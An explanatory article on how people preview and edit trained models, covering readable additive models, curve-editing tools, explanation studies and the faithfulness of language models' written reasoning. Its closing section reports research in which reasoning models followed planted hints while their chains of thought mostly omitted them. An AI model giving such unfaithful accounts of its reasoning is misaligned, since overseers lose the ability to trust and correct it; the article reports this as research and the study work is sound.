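# Previewing and Editing What a Machine-Learning Model Will Do Before It Is Deployed

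## What does it mean to preview or edit what a model has learned?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a loan application or a question in English, and computes an output using numbers derived from examples during an earlier process called training. People design the program's overall structure and choose the examples, but the rule that connects inputs to outputs, called the model's learned decision logic, comes out of training. Previewing a model means finding out, before its release, what it will do. Editing it means deliberately changing one of its behaviours without retraining the whole model from the start. Programmers routinely do both with ordinary software, but both are harder with trained models, as a comparison with a simple written rule shows.

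### A written rule and a trained model

Suppose a lender writes a rule that approves a loan if the applicant's yearly income is at least four times the yearly repayments. Anyone can read the rule, and a tester can check it at its threshold. With repayments of 10,000, an income of 40,000 should lead to approval and an income of 39,999 to refusal. If the lender finds the rule too strict, a programmer changes "four" to "three", and everybody knows in advance that the result will change only for applicants who earn at least three but less than four times their repayments.

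Now suppose the lender collects 100,000 past loans instead, each with 20 facts about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid, and trains a small neural network on them. A neural network is a model that consists of layers of simple units, with a number attached to each connection between units. With 50 units in its middle layer, the lender's network calculates, apart from a few constants:

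score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v₅₀a₅₀, where each a is the larger of 0 and w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The x's are the 20 facts about one applicant, written as numbers. The v's and w's are the weights. Each unit has its own set of 20 w's, so the network has 1,050 weights in all. The a's are the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for this applicant. Unlike the weights, they change from one applicant to the next. The lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off.

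No line of this program contains "four times". Income enters all 50 sums, each time mixed with 19 other facts, so the income at which a refusal turns into an approval differs from applicant to applicant. A programmer can overwrite any weight in a second, but changing a single w shifts the score of nearly every applicant for whom that unit's activation is above zero, and most of them are unrelated to the complaint that prompted the change. Some trained models are simple enough for a person to read in full, but most sizeable networks are not.

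### Training, language models and system prompts

Training sets a model's weights, the strengths of its connections, without anyone deciding what an individual weight should stand for. When the model makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model performs better, and it repeats this many times over a large body of data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

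A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. It is much larger than the lender's model. The two models used in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) have about six and eight billion weights, which is small for large language models. Developers build such a model in stages. Pre-training exposes it to billions or trillions of examples and gives it a broad base of information. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter training run that adapts the model to a purpose, for instance by using a collection of radiological images. Full retraining means starting again with corrected data or a corrected objective.

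Besides the model, most chat products have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary sentences that a developer or deploying organisation places before the user's conversation. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes several lines that list the company's other products in case a user asks about them. An article in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, cites a line from an earlier Claude model's prompt about leaving out bullet points and bold type when a person requests plain formatting. Unlike anything in the model's weights, such a line can be read and rewritten by anyone who can read English, but only a preview can show how closely the model will follow the new wording.

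### Three kinds of preview

One way to preview a model is to read it, which means inspecting its structure and weights, or an explanation derived from them, to work out what it will do. Reading the four-times rule is enough to predict everything it will do. For a large network, people read a summary of the calculation, which may omit the part that matters. Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of general-purpose models as still poorly understood.

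A tester can also run the model on chosen cases and record the outputs. This shows how the model actually behaves, and the tester doesn't need to understand its weights, but there are usually too many possible inputs to test them all. If each of the 20 facts on a loan application could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ possible applicants, and a computer that scored a million of them every second would need about three million years. For a language model, the possible inputs are all the texts that anyone might type. Testers therefore work with a sample, and how useful the preview is depends on how closely that sample resembles what people later do with the product.

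The remaining option is proof, a mathematical argument that covers every input in a stated range. The lender might want a proof that a higher income, with all other facts equal, never turns an approval into a refusal. Such a proof would cover even applicants nobody thought to test. But it would cover only a property that someone had stated exactly, and there is no agreed formula for a property like "gives sensible financial advice".

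### Four places to make a change

Someone who dislikes what a preview shows can change the training data, the weights, the activations, or the instructions and filters around the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on making explanations of neural networks practically useful, groups the options in nearly the same way, into training, inputs, weights and internal computations.

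Changing the training data means removing, correcting or adding examples. If a clerk had recorded a year of loan defaults as repayments, the lender would correct the records. The correction would affect the model only through another training run, and the lender cannot predict which weights that run will change.

An editing method changes a model's weights directly, by calculating which numbers to alter, and by how much, to change a certain answer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but does so by training the model on examples. Software can instead alter the activations while the model runs, for example by adding the same set of numbers to one layer's activations each time. Researchers call this steering. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the original behaviour returns when the addition is switched off.

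People can change the system around the model by rewriting the system prompt, adding a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs, or connecting a database of recent facts for the software to consult. Raising the lender's cut-off is also a change of this kind. It takes a one-line edit to a written rule, but the score the rule applies to remains as hard to interpret as before.

Full retraining would be the thorough remedy, but developers often avoid it, and for large models the reason may be expense. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, with pre-training alone occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Jung and colleagues call retraining prohibitively expensive as a way to keep a model's facts current. Some of these facts, such as who holds a political office, change every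 week somewhere in the world.

The lender, however, can easily retrain its network, which has 1,050 weights and trains in minutes on one computer. But retraining a model of any size has another drawback. It changes the weights throughout, and Orgad and colleagues warn that it risks introducing other unexpected outcomes. The new network may approve the applicant whom the old one wrongly refused, but also refuse someone whom the old one rightly approved. Engineers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The lender therefore has to repeat the tests it ran on the old network. Smaller edits can also cause negative flips, because many behaviours depend on the same weights, but they start from a model that people have already examined.

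### Three tests of an edit

Researchers judge an edit by three properties. Target success, often called "reliability" in the literature, means that the edited model behaves as intended on the case the edit targets. Generalisation, often called "generality", means that the intended behaviour also appears in rephrased and logically related cases. Locality means that behaviour outside the scope of the edit does not change.

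Jung and colleagues write the tests as equations. Let f be the model before the edit and f* the model after it, where the edit is meant to make o* the answer to question q. Target success requires f*(q) = o*. Generalisation requires f*(q′) = o* for a rephrased question q′. Locality requires f*(u) = f(u) for an unrelated question u. The score on each test is the share of questions for which the equation holds.

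In their example, somebody edits a language model to name Claudia Sheinbaum as president of Mexico. The model's training data ended before she succeeded Andrés Manuel López Obrador in October 2024.

| Question after the edit | Wanted answer | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of Mexico? | Claudia Sheinbaum | Target success |
| Who currently leads Mexico? | Claudia Sheinbaum | Generalisation, to a rephrasing |
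| True or false: López Obrador is the president of Mexico. | False | Generalisation, to a consequence |
| Who was the president of Mexico in 2020? | As before: López Obrador | Locality, on a similar question |
| What is the capital of France? | As before: Paris | Locality, on a distant question |

The true-or-false question follows a pattern from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, which uses the British prime minister as its example. They define the scope of an edit as the set of all inputs whose correct answer it affects. They pay particular attention to cases near the boundary: questions just inside the scope that take some reasoning to connect with the new fact, and questions just outside that only resemble it, such as the one about 2020. An editing method may do well on the question about the capital of France and still make the model answer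 that Sheinbaum was in office in 2020.

Two deliberately bad edits show why one score is never enough. A program that answers "Claudia Sheinbaum" to every question has perfect target success and generalises to every rephrasing, but its locality is close to zero. A program that substitutes her name only when the question exactly matches the first row of the table has perfect target success and locality, but no generalisation.

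As the equation shows, locality measures agreement with the original model, not accuracy. If the original model gave Lyon as the capital of France, a perfectly local edit about Mexico would leave that mistake in place.

Generalisation is the least settled of these ideas. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) limits it to inputs with the same meaning as the original question, while *UniEdit* (2025), a set of test questions for editing methods, extends it to queries related to the edited fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls everything that must change because of an edit its ripple effect, which can be large or small. In the paper's examples, moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city and much else, while updating the siblings of the musician Prince would change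 little.

The designer of a test must also decide which other facts should change when one fact is edited. In the worked example in *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. By the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, Alice's mother must then become Carol's spouse, Mary, but many real families don't fit that rule. A generalisation score that includes such consequences therefore depends partly on the rules the designer chose, and two such scores are comparable only if their designers chose the same rules.

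### Who can do what

Which of these previews and changes a person can make depends on their access to the model. Developers, meaning the organisations that train models, have the weights, can observe the activations, and usually have the training data and logs of past use. They can therefore attempt every kind of preview and intervene in all four places. Orgad and colleagues note that most methods in research on explaining networks need direct access to weights and activations.

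A deploying organisation uses a model in a product or service, as when a bank builds a customer-service assistant on another company's language model. The bank usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text and receive text back. It can run the model on its own test cases, write the system prompt, add filters and connect its own database, but it cannot inspect the model's weights. The exception is an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for download. The bank can fine-tune, steer and edit such a model, though it may still lack the training data. The lender that trained its own small network is both developer and deploying organisation.

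End users work through the product's settings and the conversation. They can try out questions, state preferences, and sometimes choose among models. According to Anthropic's published prompt, users of its chat interface can switch models in the middle of a conversation. But users' instructions carry limited weight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes instructions from OpenAI, developers (here, outside companies that build on its models) and users, and assigns each instruction a level of authority to settle conflicts. In presenting its new constitution for Claude in 2026, Anthropic names the same three parties but calls the outside companies operators.

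Users often cannot read the instructions that rank above their own. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, but according to Lawfare, other laboratories keep theirs private, and prompts can change rapidly. A user who liked a product's answers last week may be using the same model weights under different instructions today.

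## When can a person read and edit the whole model?

The lender's network is hard to read because every unit mixes an applicant's income with 19 other facts. Some kinds of model keep the facts separate. Their decision logic still comes from training, but a person can read all of it, calculate any prediction by hand, and edit one piece knowing exactly which predictions will change. Much of the research on reading and editing whole models concerns one such kind, the generalised additive model (GAM).

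### A model made of curves

A GAM adds up separate contributions, one for each fact, or feature, of a case:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The x's are the features of one case, such as a patient's age and temperature. Each f is a function of a single feature. Training determines its shape, and a person can draw it as a curve, with the feature's value along the bottom and its contribution to the score up the side. The constant b₀ is the same for every case. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no event such as death is the event's probability. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale where contributions add up. For a probability p, the usual scale is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, a score of −2 means about 12%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

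*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of this type that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. Its age curve is flat at −0.27 from 18 to about 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. To score a patient, the software looks up the height of each curve at that patient's values, adds the heights to b₀ and converts the total into a probability. The curves are the model itself rather than a summary of it, so anyone with a printout of them and a calculator would get the same figure as the software.

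Some effects depend on two features at once. In the pneumonia data, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients, which separate curves for age and cancer cannot show. Researchers therefore often add a few terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can read as coloured maps. Caruana and colleagues used 46 single features and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gives a person 56 pictures to read.

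A doctor could check 56 pictures in an afternoon. But the same team also trained a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers showed only the six largest contributions to the prediction for each of three patients. A doctor could still trace every prediction as an exact sum, but reading the whole model was no longer practical.

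Other readable forms have the same limit. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, checked in order until one applies. In a decision tree, the answer to each question about a feature leads to another question or to a prediction. A point score adds up whole points for a handful of facts, such as two for being over 80 and one for rapid breathing, and compares the total with a cut-off. People can take in any of these at a glance when it is small, but a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endings.

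### What the pneumonia model had learned

The pneumonia work began with a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting a patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple GAM in which every curve is a straight line. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) The researchers still considered the networks too risky to use on patients.

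They had discovered the danger through another method in the comparison, which learned written rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

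The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the pattern too. They knew of ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they had no way to find out what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate them as low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, in which anyone could see and change the asthma weight.

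Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their GAM on records from the same project and found the asthma pattern again, this time as a bar below zero on a chart. In the other charts, they found two suspicious terms that the 1990s study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. The heart-rate curve also looked odd. Heart rate was recorded as 0, meaning normal or not measured, for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so there was no data behind that part of the curve.

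Testing the model on held-out patients would have done little to expose these faults. Hospitals had treated those patients the same way, so the asthma pattern would have made the predictions more accurate. The gap in the heart rates was also present throughout the dataset. Reading the model helped because a doctor could compare each curve with knowledge missing from the records.

### What a single edit leaves behind

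Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the asthma term by either setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. An example with invented numbers shows the effect of setting it to zero. Suppose an elderly patient has asthma and uses an inhaler. The model's constant is −2.0, age contributes +0.9, asthma −0.4 and inhaler use −0.3, and everything else contributes nothing.

| Invented example | Sum in log odds | Predicted risk of death |
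|---|---|---|
| Model as trained | −2.0 + 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −1.8 | 14.2% |
| Asthma set to 0 | −2.0 + 0.9 + 0 − 0.3 = −1.4 | 19.8% |
| Asthma and inhaler use set to 0 | −2.0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0 = −1.1 | 25.0% |

Deleting the asthma contribution changes the prediction by exactly the calculated amount. Yet the patient's predicted risk is still about five percentage points too low. People who use inhalers are largely the same people who have asthma, so training split the effect of intensive care between the two features, and the inhaler feature still lowers the prediction. The real pneumonia data have no inhaler feature, but the term for chronic lung disease may hold part of the same effect.

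Target success and locality are easy to guarantee in a GAM. Setting the contribution for asthmatics to zero cannot affect anyone without asthma, though any paired term involving asthma needs its own edit. Generalisation is harder, because the editor has to think of related features, such as inhaler use, that may also need editing.

Retraining without the asthma feature could make the problem worse. Caruana and colleagues point out that removing a feature and retraining changes the curves of correlated features. In the invented example, inhaler use would become the best remaining sign of asthma, so its contribution might grow from −0.3 to −0.6. The direct edit at least leaves the other curves unchanged.

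The 25.0% is the prediction for a similar person without asthma, so even that is not the patient's true risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, asthmatics who stay out of hospital are at much higher risk than other patients, but the records can't be used to estimate how much higher if few asthmatics went without intensive care. A doctor who redraws the bar above zero has to supply the number from medical knowledge.

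### Editing curves on a screen

A programmer can change a curve with a few lines of code, but the people who know that a curve is wrong are often doctors or lawyers. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free program that runs in a web browser and lets these experts edit curves without writing code. Physicians on the research team used it on the pneumonia model and on another GAM that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

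The user loads a trained GAM and a sample of cases for checking. The program displays the curve of one feature, and the user draws a box around the part that looks wrong. In the pneumonia model, for instance, the predicted likelihood of death jumps by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, which might cause a hospital to underrate patients just below that age. A toolbar then offers several operations. Besides dragging the selected part up or down, the user can do the following:

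| Operation | Effect on the selected part | Use in the medical models |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolate | Draws a straight line between its two ends | Replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87 |
| Make monotone | Forces it only to rise, or only to fall, with as little change as possible | Removed dips in sepsis risk at temperatures around 104–105.5°F |
| Align | Levels it to the value at one end, or to the average | Gave patients over 100 the same pneumonia risk as slightly younger ones |
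| Delete | Sets it to zero | Removed the effect of asthma |

The physician edited the sepsis model's breathing-rate curve with the monotone tool instead of a straight line, because a straight line would have erased a plateau. Many children with breathing rates in that range have ordinary asthma or bronchiolitis and probably don't need sepsis treatment.

During the edit, a panel recalculates accuracy and similar measures for the original model, the last version and the current one. The user can limit the calculation to the selected cases or to a subgroup such as women, which helps because overall figures barely change after small edits. For example, levelling the risk for patients over 100 lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but among the 28 patients in the sample whom the edit affected, the model now wrongly classified two survivors as deaths.

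Another panel shows which features are associated with the selected part. It compares the selected patients with the whole training set on each feature and lists the features with the largest differences first. Gender ranked high for patients over 100, since more women than men reach that age, so the physicians knew that their edit would mostly affect women. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), which describes the prototype, explains that the panel was added because the main view handles only one feature at a time. The panel could lead a doctor from asthma to inhaler use, but it does not calculate how much of a deleted asthma effect remains in the inhaler curve.

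The program stores every accepted edit as a snapshot with a timestamp and a note of the reason, so users can return to an earlier version. They have to review and confirm all their edits before saving the model.

None of this can show that an edit is right. If the checking sample comes from the same hospital records as the training data, asthmatics survive unusually often in it too, so a justified asthma edit will probably appear to reduce accuracy slightly. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on such samples as secondary and argue that people must measure an edited model in its intended use. In 2022 they were planning to do this with the sepsis model in a large hospital.

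### What seven practitioners made of it

Wang and colleagues also tested the program with seven data scientists recruited through the message board of a GAM software library. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all had built GAMs at work. Each spent about an hour with a model that uses 18 features to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. After an eight-minute tutorial, they received a list of suggested tasks, such as making the credit-score curve monotone, smoothing a sudden drop for loans between $2,000 and $4,000, and deleting the effect of an "unverified" status. They could also make other edits, and they thought aloud as they worked.

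All seven had found senseless patterns in their own models, and most already corrected them less directly. One removed features after talking to domain experts. Another worked with a legal compliance team that decided which features to keep. A third trained several versions and picked an accurate one whose curves ran in the expected direction, and a fourth had written software that smoothed curves automatically. Two needed to remove odd patterns because lenders have to give applicants explanations, and one based on such a pattern may make no sense to them.

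The seven participants rated the program an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all gave it 7 for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to edit. In the loan model, applicants with almost no debt score worse than those with a little. Five participants found this plausible, because people without debts may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one to keep the curve running in a single direction and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable with raising it and would have asked finance experts first. One participant worried that anybody could write any relationship into a model, regardless of the data.

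The study gives good evidence that people who can read a model may still disagree about what it should do. Its seven participants were volunteers who already used GAMs, so it cannot show how well the program would suit practitioners in general. It also did not measure whether the edited models made better decisions about new loans.

### Rewriting the explanation of a network

GAM Changer requires a model that is already readable. In *Editable XAI* (XAI stands for "explainable AI"), Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to give users similar control over a small neural network. Their program, CoExplain, trains a decision tree to imitate the network and shows the tree to the user. The user can rewrite the tree, and the program converts the result back into a network. Each question in the tree becomes a pair of units, one for "yes" and one for "no". The next layer combines the answers along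 each path, and the last layer collects the paths that end in the same prediction.

CoExplain can also suggest improvements when the user asks, by training the converted network on data. It can adjust only the thresholds, such as changing "older than 38" to "older than 40", or reorganise the whole tree. The user can limit how far the result can depart from the original rules.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 43 people from a university, aged 19 to 30. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain's suggestions. Everyone worked on three tasks, predicting income, house prices and heart disease from four or five features. For each task, they guessed the model's output in 20 cases, both before and after seeing the tree. To create a conflict between user and model, the researchers split each dataset into two differing parts, trained the original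 model on one, and gave participants a guideline rule derived from the other.

| Average result | Reading only | Editing by hand | Editing with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output guessed correctly with the tree in view: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| The same: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| The same: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the kind of data it was first trained on | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
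| Model's accuracy on the kind of data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time | none | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

People who edited the tree predicted the model much better than the readers did, partly because they had written what they were predicting, whereas the readers faced a model that contradicted the rule they had just been given. The results are therefore stronger evidence that editing produces a predictable model than that it helps people understand a model somebody else trained. Editing by hand also lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by 19 percentage points, and the suggestions recovered about half of that loss. The gain on the guideline data is less certain, since the overall difference between the three groups there was not statistically significant.

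CoExplain also differs from a GAM in that the tree it displays after retraining is still an imitation of the network. In the study, tree and network agreed in about 97% of cases, but the networks had only around 150 units, and the researchers limited the trees to four levels so that participants could follow them. Chen and colleagues say the method does not directly extend to images, sound or language.

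### Named concepts between an image and a decision

A person can interpret a curve in a GAM only if they understand the feature it describes. A doctor knows what age means, but she can't learn anything from the brightness of a single pixel in an X-ray, so a GAM with a curve for every pixel would be useless to her. The pneumonia data didn't have this problem because they already included findings from the chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung, as separate features.

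A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to produce such findings. The network scores a set of named concepts from the input, and the last stage calculates the output from those scores alone. Developers train the network on images in which people have marked the concepts. The last stage can be as simple as a GAM or a point score.

Suppose the network gives "fluid around the lung" a score of 0.9 and the model predicts a high risk. A radiologist who sees no fluid can correct that patient's prediction by setting the score to 0, and the software recalculates the risk. She would edit the last stage to change how much the fluid score affects the predicted risk for every patient. Chen and colleagues demonstrate a similar arrangement for heart traces, in which software measures named intervals of the heartbeat and a decision tree derives a diagnosis from them.

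A concept score may contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose hospitals use a portable X-ray machine mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds. If developers train both stages together, the network may learn to score fluid at 0.93 on images from that machine and 0.90 on otherwise similar images, because the small difference improves the final prediction. The fluid score then also carries information about the type of machine, which none of the concepts name. Researchers call this leakage. The radiologist can't see this information in the score. When she overwrites the score with 0 or 1, she also erases the hidden information, and the prediction may shift by more or less than the fluid alone would justify.

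Restricting every concept to yes or no leaves much less room for leakage, but it may reduce accuracy if the named concepts omit something the outcome depends on. Even then, nobody can read the neural network that turns an image into concepts.

### Should important decisions require a readable model?

Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice, instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would itself be a readable model and could replace the opaque one. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and users may not know which. Rudin also rejected the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are a table of meaningful facts, many models tend to fit the data about equally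 well, and she thought some of them were likely to be readable.

Caruana (2017) took a similar position in a talk on medical models. He described a hypothetical model trained on a million patients and thousands of clinical features, with an excellent AUC of 0.95 on test data. He said it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could first understand and edit it. His own readmission model, which has 4,000 terms, meets this demanding standard only if checking individual predictions counts as understanding the model.

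Critics usually reply that the argument works for tables but not for images or text, where a single pixel or word means little and the most accurate models are large neural networks. A ban on opaque models would then reduce accuracy, and in medicine a less accurate model can also harm patients.

For tables, the evidence mostly favours Rudin. On the pneumonia data, the GAM with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees. It beat logistic regression by about 0.014, a little less than the roughly 0.02 by which the 1990s neural networks had beaten it on the same data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tested both GAMs and neural networks, on 430 datasets in all. It found no consistent advantage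 for either on the measures those papers reported most often, and GAMs remained competitive, particularly on smaller datasets.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model of their own design on 300 tabular datasets. Without tuning for individual datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They also tested the model on a whole region of the data withheld from training, much as a lender might use a model in a new market. On 18 of the 22 datasets they considered suitable, it lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method that adds up many decision trees. More than 60% of its large average advantage came from two datasets.

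That model is less readable than the word "additive" suggests because it has a term for every pair of features, although a penalty in training pushes unneeded terms towards zero. The lender's 20 facts would need 20 curves and up to 190 maps. A person could read a version with only single-feature curves in minutes, but it did less well on the datasets where the researchers tried it. They also found pronounced bumps in some curves and maps where there were no data, so a reader needs to know where the data lie before trusting a shape.

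It would make sense for the lender to train a GAM with a few pairs of features alongside the network, and to use the network only if it is clearly more accurate. The developer of a language model doesn't have this option, because free text has no short list of features to draw curves for.

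## Do explanations of a neural network let people predict what it will do?

Developers cannot draw a language model as a set of curves, but they can still try to explain parts of it. An explanation might be a list of the words that most influenced one answer, the model's written reasons for that answer, or a description of the activations at some point inside the network. Each leaves out most of the calculation. An explanation helps with a preview only if people who have it predict the model's outputs better than people who don't.

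### How to test an explanation

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output on a new input after seeing the model or an explanation of it. Researchers measure it with two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people study a set of the model's decisions, then predict its output on other inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output after a change to that input. For instance, the lender could show an employee a refused application with an explanation and ask whether the network would still refuse it if the applicant earned 5,000 more. Work on language models, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), uses the counterfactual test.

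People can often guess a model's output without any explanation, so researchers need a baseline. They either compare people who receive explanations with people who don't, or test the same people before and after they receive them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) identify several flaws in earlier studies. Some studies asked people to predict the same outputs that the explanations described, and many explanations give the output away. Participants can also score well by giving the correct answer to each question, because a good model usually gives it too. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, and required a prediction for every case.

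### People who could see the whole formula

A model is easiest to predict when its complete formula is on the screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this case with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, while another used eight features. Some participants saw the multipliers, and others saw only the features and the predicted price. The versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

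In the first experiment, 998 people had a model and 252 worked without one. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model guessed the price it would predict for each of 12 more, then saw its prediction and estimated the sale price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions much more accurately than the other groups, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, as converted from the reported test statistic. People who saw all eight multipliers were the least accurate, below even those who saw no formula.

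Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants with the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those who had eight features and no formula. They would have done better on average by accepting its predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who saw the model's formula could have spotted the mistake from the multiplier, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the mistaken price than people who didn't see it, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers used the other experiments to look for the reason.

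| Experiment | Participants | Change in the design | Effect of seeing the formula on the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original prices | People corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | People corrected the mistake less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants received a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected the mistake less without the warning; no clear effect with it |

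Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, and the fourth experiment is consistent with this. The harm is modest, and a one-line warning removes it. The more troubling result is that the formula didn't help people catch the mistake in any of the four experiments.

The doctors who read the pneumonia model did find its faults, but they had medical knowledge and examined the curves at leisure before anyone used the model. The participants in the apartment study were members of the public who had to judge one case after another.

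### Five ways to explain a small network

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of two small but real neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Together they completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers.

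Four of the explanations used different methods. LIME runs the network on many variations of an input, fits a weighted sum to the outputs, and shows the user the weights of a few words or facts. Anchor looks for a condition, such as the presence of one word, under which the output almost always stays the same. The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The prototype method uses a specially built network that classifies each input by its similarity to stored examples, and it shows the user the closest example. A fifth explanation combined all four.

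The table shows how much the percentage of correct predictions changed after people received explanations. The first two columns group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
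| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant, LIME on the income records and prototypes in the counterfactual test. Out of 20 comparisons, about one would pass that threshold by luck. The margins of error run from 8 to 13 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a useful five-point improvement. It does show that not every reasonable explanation makes a network easy to predict.

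Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. A developer who asks users to rate an explanation may therefore learn nothing about whether it helps them predict what the system will do.

### Language models that explain themselves

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Both are easy to read, but the model learned to produce them in the same way as any other output, and they may not describe the calculation behind the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does describe that calculation.

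Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested how faithfully models' written reasoning reflects what influences their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in about 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would have had no reason to expect a different answer without the hint.

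Those two models are old, and the test is becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that it works only on models that the hints mislead, and that newer models are misled less and less often. They instead measured how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

For each question, the observer saw the model's answer and then predicted its answer to a variant, once without and once with the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

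normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, they have gained 6 of the 20 percentage points available, so the score is 30%. A score of zero means the explanation made no difference, and a negative score means it misled people.

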